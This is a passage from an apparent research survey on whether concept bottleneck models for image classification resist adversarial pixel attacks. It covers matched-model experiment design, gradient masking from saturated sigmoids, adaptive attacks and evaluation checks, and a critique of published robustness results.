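First, shuffled concepts are harder to learn. A network can learn "black wing" from a visible feature that many species share, but to learn a shuffled concept it must recognise each species in the group. The shuffled CBM may therefore have lower clean accuracy and less reliable concept scores, and it could be less robust for that reason alone.

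Shuffling also changes which species have similar codewords. Two gulls that look alike have similar concepts, so an attacker may need to change only a few concept scores to switch the prediction from one to the other. After shuffling, their codewords may differ in dozens of places, which could make the shuffled CBM harder to fool than the joint CBM. Shuffling only within groups of related species keeps most of the original distances, so a second model trained this way would show whether distance explains the result. Both experiments should use several permutations, since a single one may happen to give similar species unusually similar or distant codewords.

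We have to shuffle the concept vectors among whole classes. If we shuffled them among individual images, the labels would be noise and the network could learn little more than how common each concept is. RIVAL-10 poses a related problem because its images of the same class can have different attributes. If we gave each car the attributes of a random bird, the differences among the cars' new labels would be unrelated to the differences among their images.

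For finer control, Opsahl and Antun offer ConceptShapes, a family of synthetic datasets in which each image contains two geometric shapes. The class is the combination of shapes, and the concepts are features such as colour and outline. A setting s determines how closely the concepts follow the class. At s = 1 every class has a fixed codeword, and at s = 0.5 the concepts are independent of the class. If concept training improved robustness only near s = 1, that would suggest the codewords were responsible for the improvement.

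### Concepts as extra tasks

Each concept a network predicts is an extra task, so research on multitask learning is relevant to comparing the side-output network with the full-width network. Two of the main papers in that field reach nearly opposite conclusions.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, start with a theoretical argument. Suppose a network performs M tasks with equal weight. The gradient of its joint loss is the average of the M task gradients. If these have mean zero, the same expected squared length and the same correlation ρ with one another, the vulnerability of the joint loss is proportional to

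√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ).

With independent tasks (ρ = 0), this falls as 1/√M, because gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. For one class label and 112 concepts, M is 113 and the factor is 0.09. With the same M and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 0.71. On CUB the species determines every concept label, so the gradients may well be strongly correlated, in which case the theory predicts little reduction.

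The formula also describes an attack that raises the average loss over all tasks, but the attack that matters for a CBM raises the class loss. Someone who wants the model to mistake a crow for a gull can ignore the concepts unless changing them helps. Averaging over many tasks does not by itself make the class loss harder to raise.

Mao and colleagues tested attacks on a single task experimentally, using Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes labeled for tasks such as depth estimation and semantic segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel). They trained a ResNet-18 on each of 11 tasks alone and on all 110 pairings of a main task with one auxiliary task. They attacked the main task with 50 steps of L∞ PGD at a budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Adding the auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 cases, by 10.23% on average relative to the single-task network.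 The average gain was 23.64% for one of the depth tasks, while image reconstruction lost 0.87%.

The absolute gains from an auxiliary task can be small. Mao and colleagues tested segmentation on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. The single-task network scored 48.58 without an attack and 10.15 under 100 steps of PGD. The network trained with image reconstruction as an auxiliary task scored 49.61 and 11.22, so it still lost most of its performance under attack.

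In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 935 multitask models on Taskonomy. They confirmed the earlier result under L2 attacks, but found no reliable benefit from extra tasks under L∞ attacks or at budgets above 4/255. Larger networks did worse. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 encoders, 80% of the multitask models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

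Part of the disagreement may come from how the two papers measure robustness. Mao and colleagues compare the two networks' performance under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues mainly report the increase in error under attack divided by the clean error. Suppose an auxiliary task lowers a network's clean error from 0.10 to 0.08 and leaves its error under attack at 0.50. The first measure stays the same, but the second rises from 4 to 5.25, which makes the network look more vulnerable. Ghamizi and colleagues also give results in each task's own metric in an appendix, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole disagreement. The training also differed. Mao and colleagues gave the auxiliary task a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, while Ghamizi and colleagues weighted all tasks equally in their main experiments.

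Ghamizi and colleagues found that networks looked much more robust when equal task weights were replaced with weights that earlier work had optimised for clean performance, but the apparent gain was gradient masking. For a network trained on depth and segmentation, a PGD attack on depth raised the error by 5.74 times its clean value under equal weights and by only 1.25 times under the optimised weights. APGD, a stronger attack, raised it by 17.17 times under equal weights and 18.27 times under the optimised weights. The concept loss in a CBM also has a weight, λ, so anyone who finds that a particular λ makes a CBM robust should check the result with a stronger attack.

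Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than their number. They derive an upper bound on how much a new task can add to a network's vulnerability when all its tasks are attacked. The bound depends on the new task's gradient and the largest gradient among the existing tasks, but not on the number of tasks. An upper bound cannot show that a vulnerable task does harm, but across the four task combinations they plot, segmentation accounted for most of the increase in vulnerability. Some auxiliary tasks did help under APGD. For example, adding a second, closely related depth task lowered the relative error increase for depth from 23.88 to 13.50.

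Later work has not settled which tasks to add. *GAT* (2023) combines selected auxiliary tasks with adversarial training. On attacked images from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, this raised the area under the ROC curve from 50% (chance level) to 83%. The gain shows what auxiliary tasks can add to a defence, but it isn't evidence of how a CBM without adversarial training will behave.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, still call the choice of tasks an open question. They used 40 steps of PGD at 16/255 to attack object detectors and segmentation models for driving scenes. An attack computed on a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced the precision score of a ResNet-50 segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5, but that of a Swin transformer segmentation model only from 21.0 to 9.4. Each task had its own model, so the experiment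 did not test multitask training. The results do suggest that models with similar backbones share weaknesses even when their tasks differ, which is a reason to doubt that adding an output to the same backbone will give much protection.

None of these experiments used concepts as the extra tasks. Depth and segmentation require an answer for every pixel, while a CUB concept is one yes-or-no value that follows from the species. We therefore can't firmly predict how the side-output network will perform without training it.

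### What else to match

Even with six models, a difference in a minor training choice, such as the easily overlooked activation at the concept layer, can produce a false effect. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) trains joint CBMs with and without a sigmoid between the concept predictor and the head. Since a sigmoid can weaken the gradients that an attack uses, the matched black-box network needs the same activation as the CBM. Its head also needs the same depth. Rasheed and colleagues give the CBMs and the standard network the same head, using a single linear layer on CUB and adding a 32-unit hidden layer on Concept MNIST.

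All the models should start from the same pretrained weights and train the same layers. Opsahl and Antun kept a pretrained ResNet-18 frozen on CUB, and their model got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong on about half of the test images. The joint CBM of Koh and colleagues, which fine-tunes its backbone, gets about 3.5 concepts wrong per image on average. The backbones also differ, so freezing may not explain the whole gap. But a CBM that has barely learned its concepts is a poor test of whether concepts improve robustness.

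Data augmentation (random changes to training images, such as crops and colour shifts) should also be the same across models, although it affects them differently. A crop that removes a bird's tail leaves its species label correct but makes its tail concepts impossible to see. A strong colour shift can make the label "red belly" false. One option is to use only changes that leave the concepts intact, such as mirroring the image.

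The data split can affect the result. CUB has an official split of 5,994 training and 5,794 test images. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that the random split used in an earlier study can leak test images into model selection. On the official split, the paper reports 69.87% accuracy for a sequential CBM, about six points lower than Koh and colleagues reported for the same type of model. With gaps this large between papers, it makes little sense to compare a CBM's accuracy from one study with a black-box network's from another.

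Researchers should try the same number of training settings for each model. Opsahl and Antun ran a separate search for each model, which is fairer than reusing settings tuned for one of them. The joint CBM has a setting, λ, that the matched black-box network lacks. If researchers choose λ by robust accuracy on the test set, the CBM has several chances to score well on that set, while the black-box network has only one. Choosing λ on separate validation images avoids this.

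Clean accuracy is harder to match because it is a result of training rather than a setting. Suppose an attack reduces a black-box network's accuracy from 82.5% to 40% and a sequential CBM's from 75.7% to 38%. The black-box network has the higher robust accuracy, but it keeps only 48% of its correct answers, while the CBM keeps 50%. Robust accuracy matters more to someone relying on the model, but the share of correct answers kept is a better measure of the attack's effect. Reporting accuracy at every attack budget, starting from zero, lets readers calculate both.

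Zhang and colleagues test only on generated images that their two classifiers label the same way, and treat the shared label as correct. Both models therefore start with the same measured accuracy. However, this tends to leave out difficult images, where the models are most likely to differ, and it includes images that both misclassify. Stopping the better model's training early would also equalise clean accuracy, but would introduce a new difference in training. It is safer to save each model at several stages of training and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy.

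Finally, each model needs several training runs with different random seeds. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the difference between two models has a standard error of 1.6 points with three runs each and 0.9 with ten. The corrected contrast (C − E) − (B − A) involves four models, so its standard error is larger: 2.3 points with three runs each. Opsahl and Antun average three runs on CUB and ten on ConceptShapes.

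Testing the same trained model on different images does not replace these runs. Zhang and colleagues use five random subsets of 200 images, which may overlap. The spread across subsets shows how much the result depends on the images, but not whether a newly trained pair of models would give the same result. Small subsets also give imprecise estimates, since at 50% accuracy the standard error is 3.5 points for 200 images, compared with 0.7 for the full CUB test set.

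### Which of the six models studies have attacked

| Study | Models attacked | Contrast with a black-box network |
|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues | B, C and D | Concept training with identical layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | A and a post-hoc CBM | Shape and concept labels combined |
| Opsahl and Antun | C | None |
| Chen and Zhao | C and other concept models | None |
| Sridhar | C | None |

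Rasheed and colleagues come closest to isolating the concept loss, since their three models have the same layers. But they don't include a full-width network, which they would need to measure the effect of the narrow layer, or a shuffled CBM, which they would need to tell whether the meaning of the concepts matters. Their standard network also has higher clean accuracy on CUB. Zhang and colleagues include a full-width network but not a matched one, so any difference they find could come from the width, the concepts or the way they fitted the head.

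None of the other three studies attacks a black-box network. Sridhar's joint CBM has 312 concept units for 15 bird species, so its concept layer hardly restricts the class scores. Opsahl and Antun trained a standard network and several hybrids, in which a skip connection carries information around the concept layer, but they attacked only the plain CBM. The hybrids fall between the joint CBM and the side-output network and would have made a useful comparison.

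None of the five studies attacks a side-output network or a shuffled CBM. If a team can train only one extra model, the shuffled CBM is more useful for explaining a robustness gain on CUB, but the side-output network is more useful for deciding what to deploy. The side-output network shows whether the same concept labels would improve robustness as much in a network that does not have to base its decision on them.

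## Attacking both models equally hard

Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, and it can be too high by more for one model than for another. If an attack finds nearly every adversarial example for the matched black-box network but misses half of them for the CBM, the CBM can look more robust when it isn't. This can happen even with identical attack code and settings, because a concept layer can block the gradient that the attack follows.

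### Saturated concept scores

When a CBM has a sigmoid between its concept layer and its head, a concept unit with a raw score far from 0 passes little gradient back to the pixels. The sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), where s is its output, so the slope at a score of 10 is about 0.00005, roughly 5,500 times smaller than at a score of 0. In single-precision arithmetic, the sigmoid of any score above about 17.3 rounds to 1, so the computed slope is exactly 0. Some CBMs instead round each concept to 0 or 1 with a hard threshold, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the attack gets no gradient.

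A uniformly small gradient would do little harm, because L∞ PGD uses only the sign of each entry. The trouble starts when some units are saturated and others are not. Suppose a model predicts "crow" whenever

4·s(a₁) + s(a₂) > 2,

where a₁ and a₂ are the raw scores of two concepts. An attacker can shift the image along one direction by an amount u between −1 and 1, which gives a₁ = 10 − 20u and a₂ = 2u. At u = 0 the total is 4.5. Its slope in u is 0.5 from the second concept and −0.004 from the first, so an attack that wants to lower the total moves towards negative u. At u = −1 the total is still 4.12 and the prediction is still "crow". Had the attack gone the other way, the total would have dropped to 0.88 and the prediction would have changed.

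Concept training encourages this kind of saturation. The labels are 0 or 1, and the usual concept loss approaches zero only as the raw scores go to plus or minus infinity, so training keeps pushing them outwards. The units of the matched black-box network have no such targets. Giving both networks the same activation is therefore not enough to make the attack equally effective on both, and it is worth plotting the raw scores of both networks before attacking either. (A CBM whose head reads the raw scores, like the main joint model of Koh and colleagues, doesn't have this problem at the concept layer.)

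An early dispute shows how large the effect can be. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed saturation as a defence and reported that even 1,000 iterations of a gradient-based optimiser usually failed to fool their saturated network. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a three-layer sigmoid network with the same kind of saturation penalty. Its accuracy was 97.2% on clean images and 96.6% under FGSM, compared with 2.5% under FGSM for an ordinary version.

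But more than 98% of the gradient entries in the saturated network were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoids less steep, computed the gradient on this softened copy, and tested the resulting images on the saturated network, where accuracy fell to 1.7%. They had retrained the network, so they could not be certain the same attack would break the original.

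### Fitting the attack to the concept layer

The same trick works on a concept layer. If we divide the raw scores by 10 while computing the gradient, a unit at 10 has a slope of about 0.020 and an undecided unit has a slope of 0.025, so neither drowns out the other. We can also skip the sigmoid altogether and attack the raw scores. For a linear head with weights w, an attack that wants to turn class y into class t can minimise

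Σⱼ (w_yj − w_tj) · aⱼ(x′),

where aⱼ(x′) is the raw score of concept j on the changed image. In the crow example, this replaces the total with 40 − 78u, and the attack moves in the right direction. The new objective isn't quite the model's own, because it keeps rewarding changes to a concept that has already flipped. We therefore test every candidate image on the unmodified model and count only the successes there.

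The attack can also copy the concept scores of a real image from the target class, by minimising the squared distance between the two sets of raw scores. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used a similar attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The defence they attacked gives each class a fixed target vector and predicts the class whose vector is nearest to the network's output. The usual attack had left the defence with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rescaling the class scores lowered that to 18%, and aiming directly at each class's vector lowered it to below 0.5%. With 200 bird species, trying every target takes a lot of computation, so one might aim only at the ten wrong species with the highest scores.

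The classification loss can also weaken the gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient on a wrong class's score equals the probability the model gives that class. If the right class leads by 20, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to zero in half-precision arithmetic. A margin loss,

max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y,

where z denotes the class scores, has a gradient of 1 on the strongest wrong class and −1 on the right one, however confident the model is. It does nothing about saturation in the concept layer, so a CBM may need both changes.

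Attacking a model with a hard threshold requires a substitute gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real threshold in the forward pass, so the prediction is the model's own, but computes the gradient using the slope of a smooth function such as a sigmoid. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a defence that takes a majority vote of three networks, two of which round their activations to 2 bits. Using the substitute gradient already in the defence's code, they ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at a budget about three times as large. If a CBM samples its concepts at random, the attack should also average the gradient over many samples.

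Restarts help when the starting point determines where the attack ends up. In the crow example, PGD reaches the weak spot when it starts at u above about 0.24. That is 38% of random starts, so ten restarts succeed about 99% of the time. Restarts help less on photographs because a random start moves each of the 268,203 values of a CUB image independently, and the moves mostly cancel out. If a concept score depends equally on all of the values, a typical random start shifts it by only about a thousandth of what an attacker could achieve by moving them together.

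Step size and step count often matter more. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other, whose paper had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten attack steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. It fell to 20% after 50 steps and 10% after 250, where it levelled off. Running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0% after a few repetitions.

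Adversarial images made for one network often fool another. We can therefore compute attacks on the matched black-box network, where the gradient may be more useful, and test them on the CBM. A successful attack shows that the CBM can be fooled on that image, but a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. A softened copy of the CBM resembles it more closely than the black-box network does, and is usually a better source of attacks.

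Query-only attacks don't use gradients. Square Attack, for example, changes random square patches of the image and keeps any change that raises the loss. Others need only the predicted class. These attacks are slow, but saturation affects them less because they measure the effect of a large change directly.

An attacker can also keep the gradient but smooth it. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump with tiny changes to the image. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. The defence's paper had reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for the normally trained network and 50.0% for the adversarially trained one. The averaged attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%, so the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

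We run every attack on both models and count an image as robust for a model only if all of them fail. Fitting the attacks to the CBM alone would reverse the bias. The models don't need the same number of steps, but we increase the steps and restarts for each one until its accuracy stops falling, which may take 50 steps for the black-box network and 500 for the CBM.

### Signs that an attack is too weak

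A random search should not beat an attack that uses the gradient. If it does, the gradient is misleading. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses this check with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled from APGD, Square Attack and others. Square Attack did worse than AutoAttack against the paper's own defence, as it should, but query-only attacks did better than AutoAttack against two rival defences, CAAA and SODEF, which indicates gradient masking.

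The paper also strengthened AutoAttack by doubling the APGD steps from 100 to 200 and raising the restarts from one to ten. Accuracy barely changed for most defences but fell by about nine points for SODEF. This drop shows that SODEF's earlier figure was too high, but it doesn't prove that gradients are masked, since the attack may just have needed more steps or restarts.

Very large budgets can also show whether an attack is working. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey rectangle. The model must then give the same answer to all of them, so its accuracy can't exceed about 10% with ten equally common classes, or about 0.5% with CUB's 200 species. At a budget of 1, any image can become any other, and accuracy should be zero. If measured accuracy levels off above these values, the attack is failing.

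Black-box networks can fail this test too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks networks that read marks on ballot papers. Against one ResNet-20, an iterative attack with cross-entropy loss left 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255, where any image is allowed. Gradient masking also affected PGD and APGD with the same loss. Since masking can affect either model in a comparison, a CBM might look less robust than a black-box network only because the attack works better on it.

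These checks can only catch an attack that fails visibly. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, offer a more active test, in which we plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. The test suits CBMs with a linear head:

1. Take a test image and sample many slightly changed copies well inside the budget, plus one or more copies at its edge.
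2. Run all of them through the frozen concept predictor, and train a new two-class linear head to separate the inner copies from the edge copies.
3. If the head separates them perfectly, each edge copy is an adversarial example for the original image, because it lies within the budget and gets a different class.
4. Run the attack on this new model and record whether it finds any adversarial example. Then try about as many random points as the attack made queries.

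To pass Zimmermann and colleagues' test, an attack must find the planted example for 95% of images. It should also do much better than the random points; otherwise, the test was too easy. They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that stronger attacks could break, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. They traced this to the evaluation code, which let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

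A narrow concept layer makes the test harder to set up. The new head has much less room to separate the copies with fifteen concept scores than with 2,048 features, and a saturated layer may give all the copies nearly identical scores. We have to skip images where separation fails, so we should report the number skipped for each model. The test also can't detect when a good attack is used wrongly. In one evaluation that passed, the attack pushed images away from the class the model had predicted instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

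### Information bottleneck models

Information bottleneck models are a useful precedent because researchers credited them with robustness for much the same reason as CBMs. Their training penalises the information they keep about the input. One such model, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), turns each image into a probability distribution over the values of a narrow layer and samples from it. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) listed robustness to adversarial attacks among the method's advantages. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), reportedly outperformed adversarially trained networks without losing accuracy on unperturbed images.

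Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues re-examined both in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On MNIST, they compared a VIB with a 256-unit bottleneck to a deterministic network of the same overall structure. The VIB was far more robust under FGSM, but its accuracy stayed above 10% even at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every digit grey. They then ran 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.2, and adding restarts drove the VIB's accuracy to zero. At a budget of 0.1, enough restarts could make the VIB less robust than the deterministic network.

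On CIFAR-10, some of the deterministic control networks scored higher under 20 steps of PGD than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their adversarially trained network. The control networks had no defence, so this was the first sign that the attack was too weak. Korshunova and colleagues then combined three attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a loss based on differences between class scores, and a margin attack aimed at each wrong class in turn. The first two used 100 steps and five restarts, and the third used 200 steps and ten restarts. The deterministic networks' accuracy fell to zero. Results for the CEB networks varied widely between training runs, and the best kept 15.8% accuracy.

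The bottleneck may have helped a little, or the attack may still have been too weak. Korshunova and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They could see that ordinary PGD was overestimating the robustness of both models only because they also tested a deterministic network of the same structure.

They also tested the idea behind the method on an artificial problem with two features. The sign of the first feature always gives the class, and reversing it usually takes a large change. The second feature agrees with the class 90% of the time, and a change of 1 can reverse it. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the first feature. The trained VIB used both, and an attacker could fool it through the second. If an explicit penalty on information didn't remove a redundant weak feature here, there is little reason to assume that concept labels, which carry no such penalty, will do so in photographs.

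*IB-RAR* (2023) adds an information bottleneck term to the training loss. It reports more robustness than ordinary training, and gains from combining the term with adversarial training.

### Output codes

Error-correcting output codes resemble a CBM more closely. Each class gets a codeword of zeros and ones, a separate output predicts each bit, and the model picks the class with the nearest codeword. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that this might help because well-separated codewords should force an attacker to flip several bits, and training several networks should keep one perturbation from flipping them all. The sigmoid outputs also leave more room for uncertain answers than a softmax does. CUB's class-level concept labels are codewords too, but an ordinary CBM predicts all the bits with a single network.

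Verma and Swami published a defence of this kind in 2019 and reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. Verma and Swami had cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have dropped much further.

The cause was in the last few operations. Each network ended in a sigmoid. The code then took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. Some of these operations nearly cancel mathematically, but computing them numerically made the gradient unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, with five random starts for each, and counted an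 attack as successful if it succeeded at any step, not just the last. This brought accuracy below 5%.

The attack only needed a usable gradient from the final class scores back to the pixels, so it didn't have to overcome the code's redundancy bit by bit. The same is true of an attack on a CBM with 112 redundant concepts. But one broken defence doesn't show that every output code is useless. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) reports better results against adaptive attacks when the networks for different bits are independent and the codewords are well separated. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codewords.

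### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who propose a defence now usually test it against an attack designed specifically for it. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They still broke all 13 of the defences they examined, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers used. They conclude that no fixed set of attacks can replace studying the model, which makes AutoAttack a sensible minimum but not a complete evaluation.

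Running several similar attacks doesn't solve the problem either. When PGD, APGD and a momentum-based attack all showed masking on the ballot reader, *Busting the Paper Ballot* concentrated on improving APGD, on the grounds that running several iterative white-box attacks adds little over running one.

Work on CBMs is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues run APGD with cross-entropy loss through both the image generator and the classifier. They describe this as a stress test rather than a head-to-head comparison, and say their study does not replace a standard evaluation in pixel space.

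Sridhar reports numbers that cannot be right as they stand. A training penalty is meant to increase the smallest change in concept scores that flips a prediction. The reported average of this change rises from 0.46 without the penalty to 4,249 at a penalty weight of 0.1 and to about 49 million at 0.3. The model's 312 concept units have sigmoid outputs, which can saturate but always lie between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing one image's scores with those of an image predicted to be another species flips the prediction. At a weight of 0.1 the model was still 61.6% accurate, so it must have predicted many species, and the smallest change can't have exceeded 17.7 for any image.

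At Sridhar's recommended penalty weight of 0.083, the reported average is 14.3, which is possible but close to the limit. The evidence from pixels is two example images, one attacked with PGD and one with noise, on which the penalised model kept its prediction. A saturated concept layer could produce the same result without any gain in robustness. Distinguishing saturation from a real gain would require running PGD on the whole test set, first through the sigmoid and then on the raw concept scores.

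## Pixel attacks on networks with identical layers

Rasheed and colleagues provide the main evidence that a concept bottleneck protects against pixel attacks. They used PGD to attack three models with the same layers: a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and a black-box network. Because the layers are the same, the comparison measures the effect of the concept labels rather than the narrow layer.

In Rasheed and colleagues' tests without adversarial training, the sequential CBM held up better than the black-box network at the larger attack budgets, while the joint CBM was only slightly ahead. After adversarial training on CUB, the black-box network was the most robust of the three. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that CBMs, especially sequential ones, are inherently more robust than standard networks.

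### Results without adversarial training

On Concept MNIST, g has two convolutional layers with 32 filters each, a layer of 128 units, and a concept layer with ten units for the digit and two for each shape concept. On CUB, g is a fine-tuned Inception-v3 with 112 outputs. Rasheed and colleagues used one value of λ per dataset, 1 for Concept MNIST and 0.01 for CUB.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Sequential CBM against black-box network | Joint CBM against black-box network |
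|---|---|---|
| Concept MNIST, ε above 0.1 | 3.67 points ahead | 1.52 points ahead |
| CUB, no attack | behind | behind |
| CUB, ε from 0.0005 to 0.001 | behind | behind |
| CUB, ε = 0.005 | 10.7 points ahead | 1.67 points ahead |

(The paper gives the sequential CBM's lead over each of the other two models, and subtracting one from the other gives the joint CBM's lead.)

The joint CBM is the better test of the effect of concept labels, because its training differs from the black-box network's only by the concept loss. It leads the black-box network by less than two points on both datasets. The sequential CBM's g is also trained without class labels, and most of the gain on CUB appears only in that model. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that joint training may pass non-robust features on to the head. If so, training g without the class loss matters more than adding the concept loss. A joint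 CBM with a larger λ might also have come closer to the sequential one, but they did not vary λ.

Some of these margins are small enough to be noise, and Rasheed and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. If each figure comes from a single run and robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the difference between two models has a standard error of 2.8 points. The 10.7-point lead on CUB is almost four times that, but the 3.67-point lead on Concept MNIST is only 1.3 times, and both of the joint CBM's leads are well below it. If the standard deviation were 5 points, even the largest lead would be unconvincing.

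### The budgets in pixel units

How small the CUB budgets really are depends on the scale of the pixel values, which Rasheed and colleagues do not state. One clue is the code researchers usually use to load the dataset. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for concept-based models, adapts the loader of Koh and colleagues. It divides each pixel value by 255, subtracts 0.5 and divides by 2, so the network's inputs run from −0.25 to 0.25. A change of ε in those inputs is a change of 2ε on the 0–1 scale.

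The table converts the budgets into grey levels, the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

| Reported ε on CUB | Grey levels, if the attack changes 0–1 pixels | Grey levels, if the attack changes normalised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving an attacked image erases any change smaller than half a level. On either reading, this would erase every change made at ε = 0.0005, so the black-box network's lead at the smallest budgets matters only if an attacker can feed unrounded numbers into the network. The smallest change a file can store is one grey level, which falls between ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.005 on both readings. The sequential CBM overtakes the black-box network in the same range, so we don't know which is more accurate against the weakest attack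 a file can store.

Even 2.6 grey levels is about a third of the usual budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues describe the attacks as weak to moderate. But a CUB image has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and an L∞ attacker may change all of them, so the same ε allows a perturbation with a greater L2 length. On the 0–1 scale, changing every value by the full budget of 0.005 gives an L2 length of 2.6, compared with 1.7 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

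On Concept MNIST, a budget of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels if the pixels run from 0 to 1. If the researchers standardised the digits in the common way, dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.31, the same budget is about 8 grey levels. Anyone repeating these tests can avoid the ambiguity by making normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on 0–1 pixels and clips them to the correct range.

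### Why the curves cross

On CUB, the black-box network is more accurate than the sequential CBM without an attack but less accurate at ε = 0.005, so it loses more accuracy under attack. The equivalent models of Koh and colleagues had clean accuracies of 82.5% and 75.7%, respectively. If the gap here was similar, the black-box network lost about 17 points more than the sequential CBM between no attack and ε = 0.005.

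A real difference in robustness could produce this pattern. If concept labels lead g to rely on large patches of colour instead of faint textures, the sequential CBM would start lower and fall more slowly. Rasheed and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, based on their filtering argument.

Gradient masking could produce the same pattern. The sequential CBM trains g on the concept loss alone, the joint CBM gives that loss a weight of 0.01, and the black-box network doesn't use it. If a sigmoid follows the concept layer, saturation would probably be worst in the sequential CBM and mildest in the black-box network, and PGD would overestimate their robustness in the same order. Rasheed and colleagues found this order, but we would also expect it if concept labels really improved robustness. They do not mention a sigmoid between the concept layer and the head on CUB, so masking is only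 a possible explanation.

Rasheed and colleagues report that both layers of the Concept MNIST head use ReLU, including the ten class outputs. This is unusual and could also interfere with the attack. A class whose score would be negative gets a score of 0 and passes back no gradient, so PGD can follow the gradient to lower the right class's score but not to raise that rival's. If all ten scores reach 0, PGD has no gradient to follow. The three models share this head design, but their weights differ, so the attack may get stuck more often on some than on others.

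Rasheed and colleagues could have narrowed down these explanations with a stronger attack. They do not state the number of PGD steps, the step size or the number of restarts, and they ran no attack fitted to the concept layer. Sinha and colleagues had already published such attacks in the paper from which Rasheed and colleagues took Concept MNIST. A general attack other than PGD would also have helped. On several defended networks, Croce and Hein found much lower robust accuracy with AutoAttack than with any version of PGD. They attribute this to FAB, a component of AutoAttack that the networks' masked gradients affected less.

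Another missing measurement is concept accuracy under attack. Suppose the sequential CBM still recognises a crow at ε = 0.005. If its 112 concept scores barely moved, that would support the filtering account. If twenty of them flipped and the other 92 were still enough to identify the species, that would point to the redundancy of the codeword instead.

### A bottleneck that contains the answer

Ten of the Concept MNIST concepts restate the digit, so a sequential CBM trained on them first learns to classify digits in g, and h then does little more than pass on the result. The black-box network learns the same ten classes from the same images, but the digit label is applied two layers later. The 3.67-point lead could come entirely from this difference in where the label is applied, with no contribution from the concepts for curved or straight lines.

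An experiment with extra concepts supports this suspicion. Rasheed and colleagues began with the digit label as the only concept and added shape concepts step by step, measuring accuracy on clean and attacked images each time. All the models stayed highly accurate on clean images. The black-box network was always the least accurate on attacked images. The joint CBM did about as badly with up to three added concepts, then improved sharply and passed the sequential CBM at four. With more than four, its accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend.

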